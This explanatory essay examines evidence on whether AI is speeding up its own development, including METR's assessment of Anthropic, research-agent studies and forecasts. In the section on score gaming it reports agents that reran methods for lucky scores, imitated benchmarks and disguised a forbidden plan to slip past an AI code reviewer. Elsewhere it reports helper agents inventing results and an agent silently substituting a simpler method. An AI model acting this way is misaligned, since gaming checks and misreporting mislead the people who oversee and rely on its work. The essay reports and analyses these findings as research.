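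A poor result on a small test is a weak reason to abandon an idea. Suppose a new method raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 75%, and a researcher tests the old and new methods on 50 examples each. The new method will score no higher than the old one about a third of the time. With 5,000 examples each, this would almost never happen. An agent that runs six small tests and drops every idea that shows no improvement will probably discard something useful.

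This seems to conflict with Jaffe and Sherburn's finding that the best model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. But each problem in their study came with a fixed measure of success and quick feedback, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question.

### Writing and running the code

Coding agents still had trouble with this step in 2025. When a training run hit time limits in one of Trehan and Chopra's projects, the agent swapped the planned method for a simpler one, so the experiment no longer tested the original idea.

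Kirgis and colleagues' newer agents fixed rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't fix.

Anthropic tests this skill by giving each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

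Comparing the models' speed-ups is informative, but the 52-fold figure is weak evidence about real training. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code leaves to improve. Code that experts have already spent months on has far less room for improvement.

### Judging the result

Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the flaws that the human graders later named. But it listed the serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

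These rejections don't show that AI can tell good research from bad. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right every time. A fair test would include good papers and check whether the reviewer accepted them.

The agents' judgement was a bigger problem in these projects than their honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make a paper more convincing. Helper agents invented or misreported a result five times, but the main agent caught it each time.

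### Deciding what to do next

Anthropic tested this step on real working sessions from early 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher took an unhelpful direction before getting back on track, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

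Anthropic selected these cases because the researchers had made a poor choice in each. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the same model scored 64% on the poor choices and 20% on the good ones, it would match the researchers overall only if about two-thirds of their decisions were poor. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is still worth taking seriously, because the cases stayed the same while the models changed.

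An agent can do single steps well and still fail to notice when a whole project needs to start again. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours. It then argued that no such detector could exist and spent most of its remaining time defending that claim. It could not give up without writing a paper, which may have encouraged this. But both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent, so they could have started over.

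### Why cheap checking matters

AI has done much better when software can score each attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each trial took about 30 minutes on a single chip. The score came from three to five benchmarks, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

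For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also reduced the problem on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, allowing up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

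The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not run or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Still, the agents have a real advantage when results are easy to check, because they can try that many methods. In a further comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, so agents may not need people to tell them where to start on problems like these.

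To see how much checking matters, suppose that only 2% of an agent's ideas work.

| How the agent picks from 150 ideas | Chance that the idea it picks works |
|---|---|
| No check | 2% |
| A check that passes every good idea and 5% of bad ones | about 29% |
| A check that never errs | about 95% |

The last row falls short of 100% only because sometimes none of the 150 ideas works. The imperfect check catches 95% of bad ideas, but the agent starts with so many that about seven still pass, along with about three good ones.

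Time and money matter as much as accuracy. At six days and up to $3,000 each, 150 attempts like those in Kirgis and colleagues' study would take almost two and a half years if run one after another. They would cost up to $450,000, not including payment for experts to read the papers.

Chen, Wang and Qu's survey of 1,250 papers also finds that systems across the field have improved themselves most where they had more reliable checks. The survey ranks checks from formal proof, the most reliable, down to a model's opinion of its own work.

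### When the score can be gamed

A score is a useful guide for research only as long as raising it requires real improvement. Chen and colleagues searched the records of 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. In others, the agent built training data that imitated the benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI that reviewed its code. Of these tactics, only rerunning ever worked. The true rate of cheating could be higher, since the figure includes only what the monitoring system caught.

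When an agent tries many methods, luck alone can look like progress. If 150 methods have no effect and random noise typically moves a score by one point, the best of them will appear to improve the score by about 2.6 points. An agent that always builds on its highest-scoring method will accumulate these false gains even if it isn't trying to cheat.

Chen and colleagues made cheating harder by combining the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its ordinary average is 53% but its geometric mean is zero. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to others.

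A flawed score does more harm in a self-improvement loop. A company that trains its next model using methods that only appear to work gains nothing from them, and its measurements will overstate the strength of the loop. A more capable agent may also find more ways to raise the score without doing the work. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### What agents can add to well-optimised code

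The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, volunteers cut the training time on the same chips from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026) considers such contests useful evidence because they resemble real AI research and have a long record of human effort to compare agents with.

In July, METR (2026) used the speedrun to introduce the expenditure horizon, the budget above which people get more improvement than an agent does. Suppose people need $2,500 for each 1% improvement. An agent that reaches 1% after spending $500 is well ahead, since people would have reached only 0.2%. If the agent has reached only 1.2% after spending $3,000, people would have matched it for the same money, so its expenditure horizon is $3,000.

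METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then had six models try to improve a record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 per run. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

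| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Expenditure horizon, Opus 4.8 | Expenditure horizon, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizons depend heavily on the human cost, which METR calls highly uncertain. They also include the agents' spending on chips but not the volunteers', although the two contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records. The size of the improvements is firmer evidence, but it should be adjusted downward because the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected some as too brittle, such as one that stopped updating part of the model just before it reached the target. He thought most of the agents' work was "fiddling with knobs", though he praised GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads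 data.

Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, even if the agent can beat a person with a budget of $1,000. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by comparing an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 20 of them on low branches. The robot can pick those 20 quickly and cheaply. A second robot of the same height would then have no apples within reach, though a person with a ladder could still pick the other 80.

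Earlier work by people reduces the robot's usefulness less than earlier work by other robots. If people have already picked half the apples from all over the tree, the robot can still reach about ten of the remaining 50. If other robots went first, they have already taken all the low apples, so this one can't reach any. This may partly explain the small gains on NanoGPT, because METR's starting point already included some improvements made by AI.

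Cunningham and Shetty guessed, from what they called a very loose reading of the evidence, that agents in March 2026 could advance such problems by about a month of professional work before getting stuck. METR's results were much lower. At 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, Opus 4.8's gain was worth about three days.

This model compares each new generation of AI to a taller robot picking apples, which stand for research advances. Progress jumps when a new generation can reach more advances, then stalls once it has made them. These jumps can sustain a feedback loop only if each generation makes enough new advances and those advances help build the next generation.

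### Growth spurts

Progress can also surge and stall if AI improves only some parts of a system. Cunningham and colleagues consider training that needs two processes whose computing costs add up. If their efficiencies are A₁ and A₂, the overall efficiency A follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If two processes each take 50 units of effort and AI reduces the second to zero, the total falls from 100 to 50. As in Amdahl's law, progress on only one of them can at most double overall efficiency.

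The surge can look impressive while it lasts. Suppose people make both processes 20% more efficient each year. Then AI takes over the second and makes it twice as efficient in the first year, four times as efficient in the next, then eight times, and so on.

| Year | Cost of process 1 | Cost of process 2 | Total cost | Growth in overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | |
| 1 | 41.7 | 25 | 66.7 | 50% |
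| 2 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 41.0 | 63% |
| 3 | 28.9 | 0.8 | 29.7 | 38% |
| 4 | 24.1 | 0.05 | 24.2 | 23% |
| 5 | 20.1 | 0.002 | 20.1 | 20% |

In the first two years, the company's efficiency growth triples from 20% to 60% a year. By the fifth year it is back to 20%, even though AI is improving the second process faster than ever. The company ends up twice as efficient as it would have been without AI, a lead of almost four years at its old pace.

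The loop weakens because the second process accounts for a shrinking share of the cost. At first, making this process 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After two years, the same improvement raises it by only 0.15%, so any feedback through this process is about 70% weaker. That can easily reduce a loop gain from above 1 to below 1.

The limit is a factor of 2 only when the two processes start out costing the same. If the process that AI can improve makes up 90% of the cost, the limit is a factor of 10. The company could also move its human researchers to the other process, and AI might learn to improve that one too. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are cheap to check, such as in making models cheaper to run, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model, where a reliable test can mean training a large one. Growth spurts therefore seem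 likely, but their size depends on how much of the total cost goes to work whose results are cheap to check.

### Narrow and broad capability

The feedback loop requires only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capability, which helps with algorithmic research. Broad capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy, doesn't have to accelerate along with narrow capability.

Whether algorithmic efficiency and broad capability both accelerate depends on how much broad capability still gains from better algorithms. Suppose the total elasticity is 1.2, so a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency makes efficiency grow 58% faster. If each 1% gain in efficiency also reduces the effect of better algorithms on broad capability by 0.3%, that effect halves over the same tenfold gain. Broad capability then grows about 20% more slowly than before, despite the faster algorithmic progress.

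Such a split is plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, but it would be less clean than in the model. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to include much of coding and mathematics, where answers are also easy to check, and some of the progress might spread to other work.

Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at open-ended research, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on it, which makes it harder to say what the results imply for self-improvement. If companies can make most of their progress by raising well-defined scores, self-improvement could become strong even while agents still write poor papers. If the scores stop improving until someone has a better idea of what to measure, self-improvement will stall at the steps where the agents failed.

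### Training data and practice

Cunningham and colleagues cite Millidge (2025) and others for the view that a shortage of good data could hold back AI capability. Research judgement may be especially hard to learn from existing text, because scientists rarely publish their dead ends. Trehan and Chopra quote two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who found GPT-5 Pro too confident in existing methods. The mathematicians weren't surprised, since papers seldom explain why the obvious approach fails.

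One reply to this comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, which attributes most algorithmic progress to methods that get more out of the same training text. Doubling what a model learns from each page has the same effect as doubling the amount of text. But the study measured how well models predict text, and learning more from existing text does not help with knowledge that nobody wrote down.

The other reply is that AI can make its own data. About 74% of the methods in Chen and colleagues' study used training material produced by the target model itself. In a separate test, they asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had around 2,400 examples and raised the model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The test covered only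 the ten faults, and the agent had been trying to raise the same kind of score used to judge it. Still, a weaker model produced useful training data for a stronger one, and a self-improvement loop would have to repeat that step many times.

AI can also create practice problems, with one copy of a model setting them and another solving them. Chen, Wang and Qu report that training on self-made data works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse where they can't. Without an outside check, a model can reinforce its own mistakes or produce less and less varied work. So AI can supply plenty of examples but has more trouble telling which are good.

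Training AI on whole research projects would be slow. A computer that checks one coding answer a minute can check 10,000 in a week, but 10,000 six-day projects would take 164 years one after another, or six days on 10,000 sets of chips. A reliable AI judge of research would help by stopping bad projects early and rewarding good decisions along the way. Kirgis and colleagues think such a judge could lead to quick progress through reinforcement learning, but their two rejected papers could not show whether one exists yet.

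## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

AI can speed up its own development by helping human researchers, even without running whole research projects. Until November 2026, most of the evidence for this came from AI companies' own surveys and code counts. METR then published an assessment of Anthropic based on eleven weeks with the company's internal data. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mainly because of AI. This is the strongest evidence so far, but it covers only one company, and outsiders can't check most of it.

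### What METR saw

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times. Mowshowitz reproduces METR's list of the data it received, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, and spending on AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

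METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). This let it put released and unreleased models on one timeline without the distortions that release dates cause. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express), three of the unreleased models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. METR did not try these models itself and had not asked to.

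METR controlled its methods and conclusions and took no payment from Anthropic, though it got free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising the company's redactions.

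That dependence could push the result either way. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome rapid progress. But its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down, and a finding that AI progress is accelerating is bad news for safety.

### How fast Anthropic's scores have risen

The AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the company can calculate it for models that nobody outside Anthropic has used. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress in a year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

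When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in the spring, it estimated that its leading models up to Opus 4.6 had been improving by about 13.6 AECI points a year. If that was also the pace in METR's earlier period, a pace 1.9 times as fast would be about 26 points a year.

| Analysis | Recent growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
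| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

Brinsa explains that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on how METR analysed the scores, especially its assumption about how difficulty varies among the tasks in a benchmark. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. If the figure were 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to explain, so the benchmark scores alone don't establish a doubling.

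Assumptions about difficulty matter more now because Anthropic's models solve nearly everything in many of the company's benchmarks. In the formula behind Epoch's index, with a slope of 1, a one-unit gain in capability raises a score from 50% to 73% in the middle of the range but only from 95% to 98% near the top. If a few faulty questions move a score by two percentage points, the estimated capability changes by less than a tenth of a unit in the middle and by about two-thirds of a unit near the top. And if the last unsolved tasks are much harder than the formula assumes, solving a few of them takes a large gain in capability.

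METR offers two explanations for why the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may have been too low, which would mean 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would give less reason to lower the estimate.

The index also leaves out much of what researchers do. Infobae reports METR's warning that the AECI measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. But METR also cites evidence that AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. Neither point is enough to correct the 1.9 estimate, and it is safest to apply the estimate only to well-specified tasks.

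### One jump or a lasting change

A single large improvement can look like a faster pace of progress for months. In this example, a company's score has been rising by 14 points a year.

| Month | Old pace continues | One extra jump of 7 points in month 6 | Pace doubles from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 | 10.5 | 17.5 | 21 |
| 12 | 14 | 21 | 28 |

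At month 6, comparing the latest score with the first doesn't show whether a company made a single jump or doubled its pace. By month 12, the company with the single jump has averaged 1.5 times its old pace, while the other has kept up twice its old pace.

Anthropic's public models in the spring of 2026 looked more like the single jump. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 AECI points above the company's earlier trend line, but the later Opus 4.7 scored only about one point above that line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests, as Todd did, that Anthropic may have trained it with an unusually large amount of compute, which would make the faster pace temporary.

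The newer, unreleased models are evidence against the single-jump explanation. After a single jump, adding later models should lower the estimated acceleration, as it does in the table. But Infobae reports that the estimate rose from 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.9 when METR added newer models. The increase is small compared with the uncertainty, and two separate jumps would produce the same pattern. Still, a lasting change is now more likely than it was in the spring.

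### Was the earlier period unusually slow?

The result also depends on the period used for comparison. If Anthropic's scores now rise by 26 points a year, that is 1.9 times an earlier pace of 13.6 points, 1.6 times a pace of 16, and 1.3 times a pace of 20. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Anthropic's later release of reasoning models, which Epoch AI links to the industry's acceleration, could plausibly explain its slow start. Its first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, five months after OpenAI's. Anthropic therefore had no public reasoning model for almost a year of the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and some of its later gains could come from catching up.

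Public models across the industry show no comparable doubling. If the best score on Epoch's index had risen by 14 points a year until October 2025 and 28 points a year afterwards, it would have reached about 178 by September 2026, but GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, would attribute this to unreleased models, but then other companies would need large unreleased gains too, and nobody has published comparable data for them. For now, METR's finding is evidence about Anthropic and may not apply to the whole industry.

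### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had the company's records of training compute, and an increase large enough to double the pace would have been hard to miss. Suppose that half of the earlier progress, or 7 points a year, came from compute. At Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 6.5 points for each 2.72-fold increase, compute would have been growing almost threefold a year. If algorithms kept contributing 7 points a year, doubling total progress would require 21 points a year from compute, which would have to grow about 25-fold annually. The example assumes that AECI points are comparable to Epoch's, but a moderate error in that assumption wouldn't close the gap between threefold and 25-fold growth.

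METR's statement does not cover every use of computing power. Anthropic could have used more for experiments or for running AI researchers while its training compute grew at the old rate. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, according to Brinsa. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they now try many more.

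METR weighed accounts like these and used its judgement to estimate that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. It thought that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution had grown since then. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, though METR found them hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

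The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not its share of the work. If the company's pace has doubled, AI added 0.8 times the old pace, and without AI the company would still be moving at 1.2 times the old pace.

| Pace compared with the earlier period | Pace without AI's added help | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
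| 3 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |

The table keeps the share at 80%, although this is also very uncertain. If AI caused only half of a doubling, its speed-up would be 1.3 times. These figures also measure only the help AI gave beyond what it was already giving in the earlier period, when Anthropic's staff were using older models to write code.

Nearly all of this help came from AI assisting people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" in such autonomous work and thought it could become important soon. The predominance of assistance fits the research projects in which agents handled the code well but made poor decisions, because a person makes those decisions when AI assists.

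### Twice as fast is not yet self-sustaining

METR's finding does not meet the test for self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's staff and compute were still growing. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but growth at the earlier rate still contributed to progress. If compute provided half of the earlier gains, as in the example, the figures would be as follows.

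| Source of progress | Points a year before | Points a year in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 7 | 7 |
| Better algorithms and data | 7 | 21 |
| Total | 14 | 28 |

Suppose a company's progress doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, while growth in training compute still contributed 7 of them. Better algorithms and data would then have to contribute 21 points a year, three times as many as before. If training compute stopped growing, the company would at first still improve by 21 points a year, 50% faster than its original total rate. Tripling the contribution from algorithms and data is a larger change than "twice as fast" suggests, and it would be important even without self-sustaining acceleration.

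But the 21 points also depend on outside inputs. Anthropic tests its ideas on a growing stock of chips, it has been hiring, and its AI researchers need computing power of their own. If a company buys twice as many chips to run twice as many agents, the extra progress can be credited to either AI or the larger budget. METR's 80% doesn't separate the two.

Companies can also increase the number of agents quickly by moving chips from other work. OpenAI, for example, raised the share of its research compute for coding models 100-fold. Like the rising share for reinforcement learning, a company can make this gain only once. Anthropic has not published the equivalent figure, but if its share rose similarly in 2026, part of the acceleration METR measured is temporary.

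METR had about one year of data after the change. A year of growth at twice the earlier rate could be the start of a feedback loop or a brief burst from a one-time increase in a company's research effort.

To tell these apart, researchers would need to know whether AI's contribution keeps rising as models improve. METR says its estimate could be too low, partly because there is evidence that some growth rates have recently increased further, but the public version of its assessment omits the details. METR also reports no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. That supports forecasting continued rapid progress, but a company that keeps buying chips can avoid a bottleneck that would stop a company with a fixed supply. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment,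 and it isn't confident in its conclusion.

Before this finding, METR thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so some other input would have to increase enormously. AI labour now seems to be that input. METR therefore sees a significant risk that further improvements in AI will accelerate progress again, though it does not claim that AI improvements already do this without outside help.

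### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, which was about 100 pages long before redaction. METR could say when a conclusion depended on something Anthropic had removed, and it published its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what was removed.

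Bot Mutiny reports that the missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Economists would need much of this to calculate the return to research or the loop gain. Readers therefore know that METR considers rapid acceleration likely, but they can't use its evidence in the models that would show whether the acceleration can sustain itself.

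METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even with access to it, both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions more of a problem, since readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its facts.

McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and help other companies go faster, which would make the risks worse. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wishes it had redacted less. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the full evidence.

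McCandlish's argument is strong for research methods, because a new training technique could help a competitor within weeks. It is weaker for totals, such as the factors by which algorithmic efficiency, research staff, experimental compute and agent spending each grew in the same year. Outsiders would learn something about Anthropic's strategy from those four numbers but little about how to copy its research, and they could use them to estimate how strong the feedback loop is.

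### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company needs as its models become more dangerous. The version that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold's two conditions. First, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, capabilities improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, AI's automation of that research, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, must be a plausible cause of the speed-up.

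This kind of threshold addresses a criticism METR made earlier in the year. The argument in Anthropic's February risk report was about AI automating research completely. METR objected that AI could add to the danger by speeding up research substantially before it automated everything. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence.

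In August Anthropic published another risk report. According to Benzinga (2026), the report concluded that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic said it had become less confident in this conclusion because its most concrete tests were too easy to show further improvement.

The private version was much closer to the threshold. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that it was plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two". KSL quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

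METR made these objections in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it published on the same day as the assessment. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's later statements left the question open. In its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz. In the filing for its share sale, shortly before METR's assessment appeared, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

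Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities: the overall pace of progress and AI's contribution to it. The overall pace could double even if AI alone sped progress up by less than that, as in the earlier example, where AI's speed-up was 1.7 times. But the policy, as Cotra describes it, requires the overall pace to double and AI to be a plausible cause. On METR's central estimate, Anthropic meets both conditions, so Cotra's reading is reasonable. The strongest objection is that the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, and METR's comparison period may have been slower than that.

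Meeting this threshold would not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because both conditions allow staff and compute to grow. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against the policy. That analysis would be most useful if it justified the comparison period and reported how fast the company's staff and research compute had grown.

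### What companies report about automation

Anthropic has also tried to measure the share of its research that AI does. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, with people still supervising the work. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so outsiders would need to check a sample against researchers' judgement.

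Even an accurate share would not show how much faster the company is moving. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1/0.74, or 1.35 times. If AI also made people 1.3 times as fast at the other 74%, the total speed-up would be about 1.76 times. For the company to reach the 1.7 times implied by METR's central estimates, AI would therefore also have to substantially speed up the work that people still lead. This agrees with what Anthropic's staff told METR.

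The share can also rise without speeding up existing research. Suppose people do 100 projects, and the company adds 35 less important ones that AI leads. AI then leads 26% of all projects, but the original 100 take as long as before. To interpret the index, readers would need to know whether AI took over work that people used to do and how much that work mattered.

In September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set research priorities. Over half of its successful four to eight hour tasks needed human intervention, so it is still far from a researcher who works alone. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

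The intern describes what AI can do, and the 100-fold increase in the compute share for coding models describes how much compute OpenAI devotes to it. A company could increase both without its algorithms improving much faster. Nobody outside OpenAI has done an assessment like METR's at the company, so OpenAI's figures are evidence that it is automating research, but not of how much the automation speeds up progress.

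Google has published even less evidence. Its parent company, Alphabet, said in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code. Anthropic's figure is higher, at over 80% of merged code in May, but neither percentage measures how much more useful research the companies complete. AI could write half the code and still save no time if people spent as long checking it as they once spent writing it.

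### The sceptical case

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, but argues that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He doubts that even fully automating research would cause an intelligence explosion, partly because new discoveries are getting harder to make and maintaining the same pace takes more and more resources. He also suggests that companies may need better AI just to keep progress from slowing.

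AI could therefore do a great deal of research without visibly accelerating progress. Suppose that progress would slow by 30% over the next two years because the remaining problems are harder, but AI makes research 1.43 times as fast. The two effects cancel, since 0.7 × 1.43 is about 1, so the trend would look the same as before despite AI's contribution.

METR's assessment is evidence that AI has recently more than offset the rising difficulty at Anthropic. It also makes Naam's estimate of the loop look low. If by strength he means the loop gain, his figures imply a gain of 0.1 to 0.2. A steady loop that weak would make long-run growth only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast as growth from outside inputs alone. In the earlier example, algorithms and data contribute 21 points a year, and AI accounts for 80% of the 14-point increase. Without AI's added help they would contribute 9.8 points, so AI makes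 this part of progress 2.1 times as fast. A steady loop would need a gain of about 0.53 to produce that speedup.

We can't tell from that comparison whether the loop is close to sustaining itself, because the formula assumes that growth has settled at a steady rate and gives a gain below 1 for any finite speed-up. The true gain could be higher if AI's contribution is still rising, or lower if much of the increase came from a one-time shift of chips to AI agents. METR's evidence therefore weakens Naam's claim that the loop is very weak, but it doesn't show that the loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

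Naam's objection to benchmarks is stronger. In his November article, he argues that researchers tend to test AI on tasks with clear answers because a computer can score them, and that these tests therefore underrepresent messy real-world work. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, so both could be right. Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast on such tasks while their ability to do open-ended research improves much more slowly.

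Naam's data come mostly from OpenAI and Google, so he can't test for acceleration at the company where the evidence for it is strongest. He also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change his view.

### Whether discoveries have accelerated

If AI speeds up research, the number of discoveries should eventually rise. Counting discoveries is a useful check because it does not depend on benchmark scores or researchers' impressions of their own productivity. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR plotted all the data it could find on discoveries in several fields and looked for changes in the slope.

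| Kind of discovery | Change in pace |
|---|---|
| Security flaws in software | Sharp acceleration |
| Mathematical results | Some acceleration, though harder to measure objectively |
| Optimisations | No dramatic acceleration |

METR calls these observations very loose, but they fit the pattern that AI helps most where results are easy to check. A researcher can often confirm a security flaw by using it to break into a test system. Optimisations are also easy to check, but people may already have found most of the easy ones in well-known problems.

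Of the three kinds, optimisations are the closest to the improvements that make AI training cheaper, so their steady pace is some evidence against a general acceleration of algorithmic research. But METR had only public discoveries, and companies have good reason to keep cheaper training methods secret, so Anthropic could have doubled its pace by August without changing the public record.

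## What forecasters expect, and why they disagree

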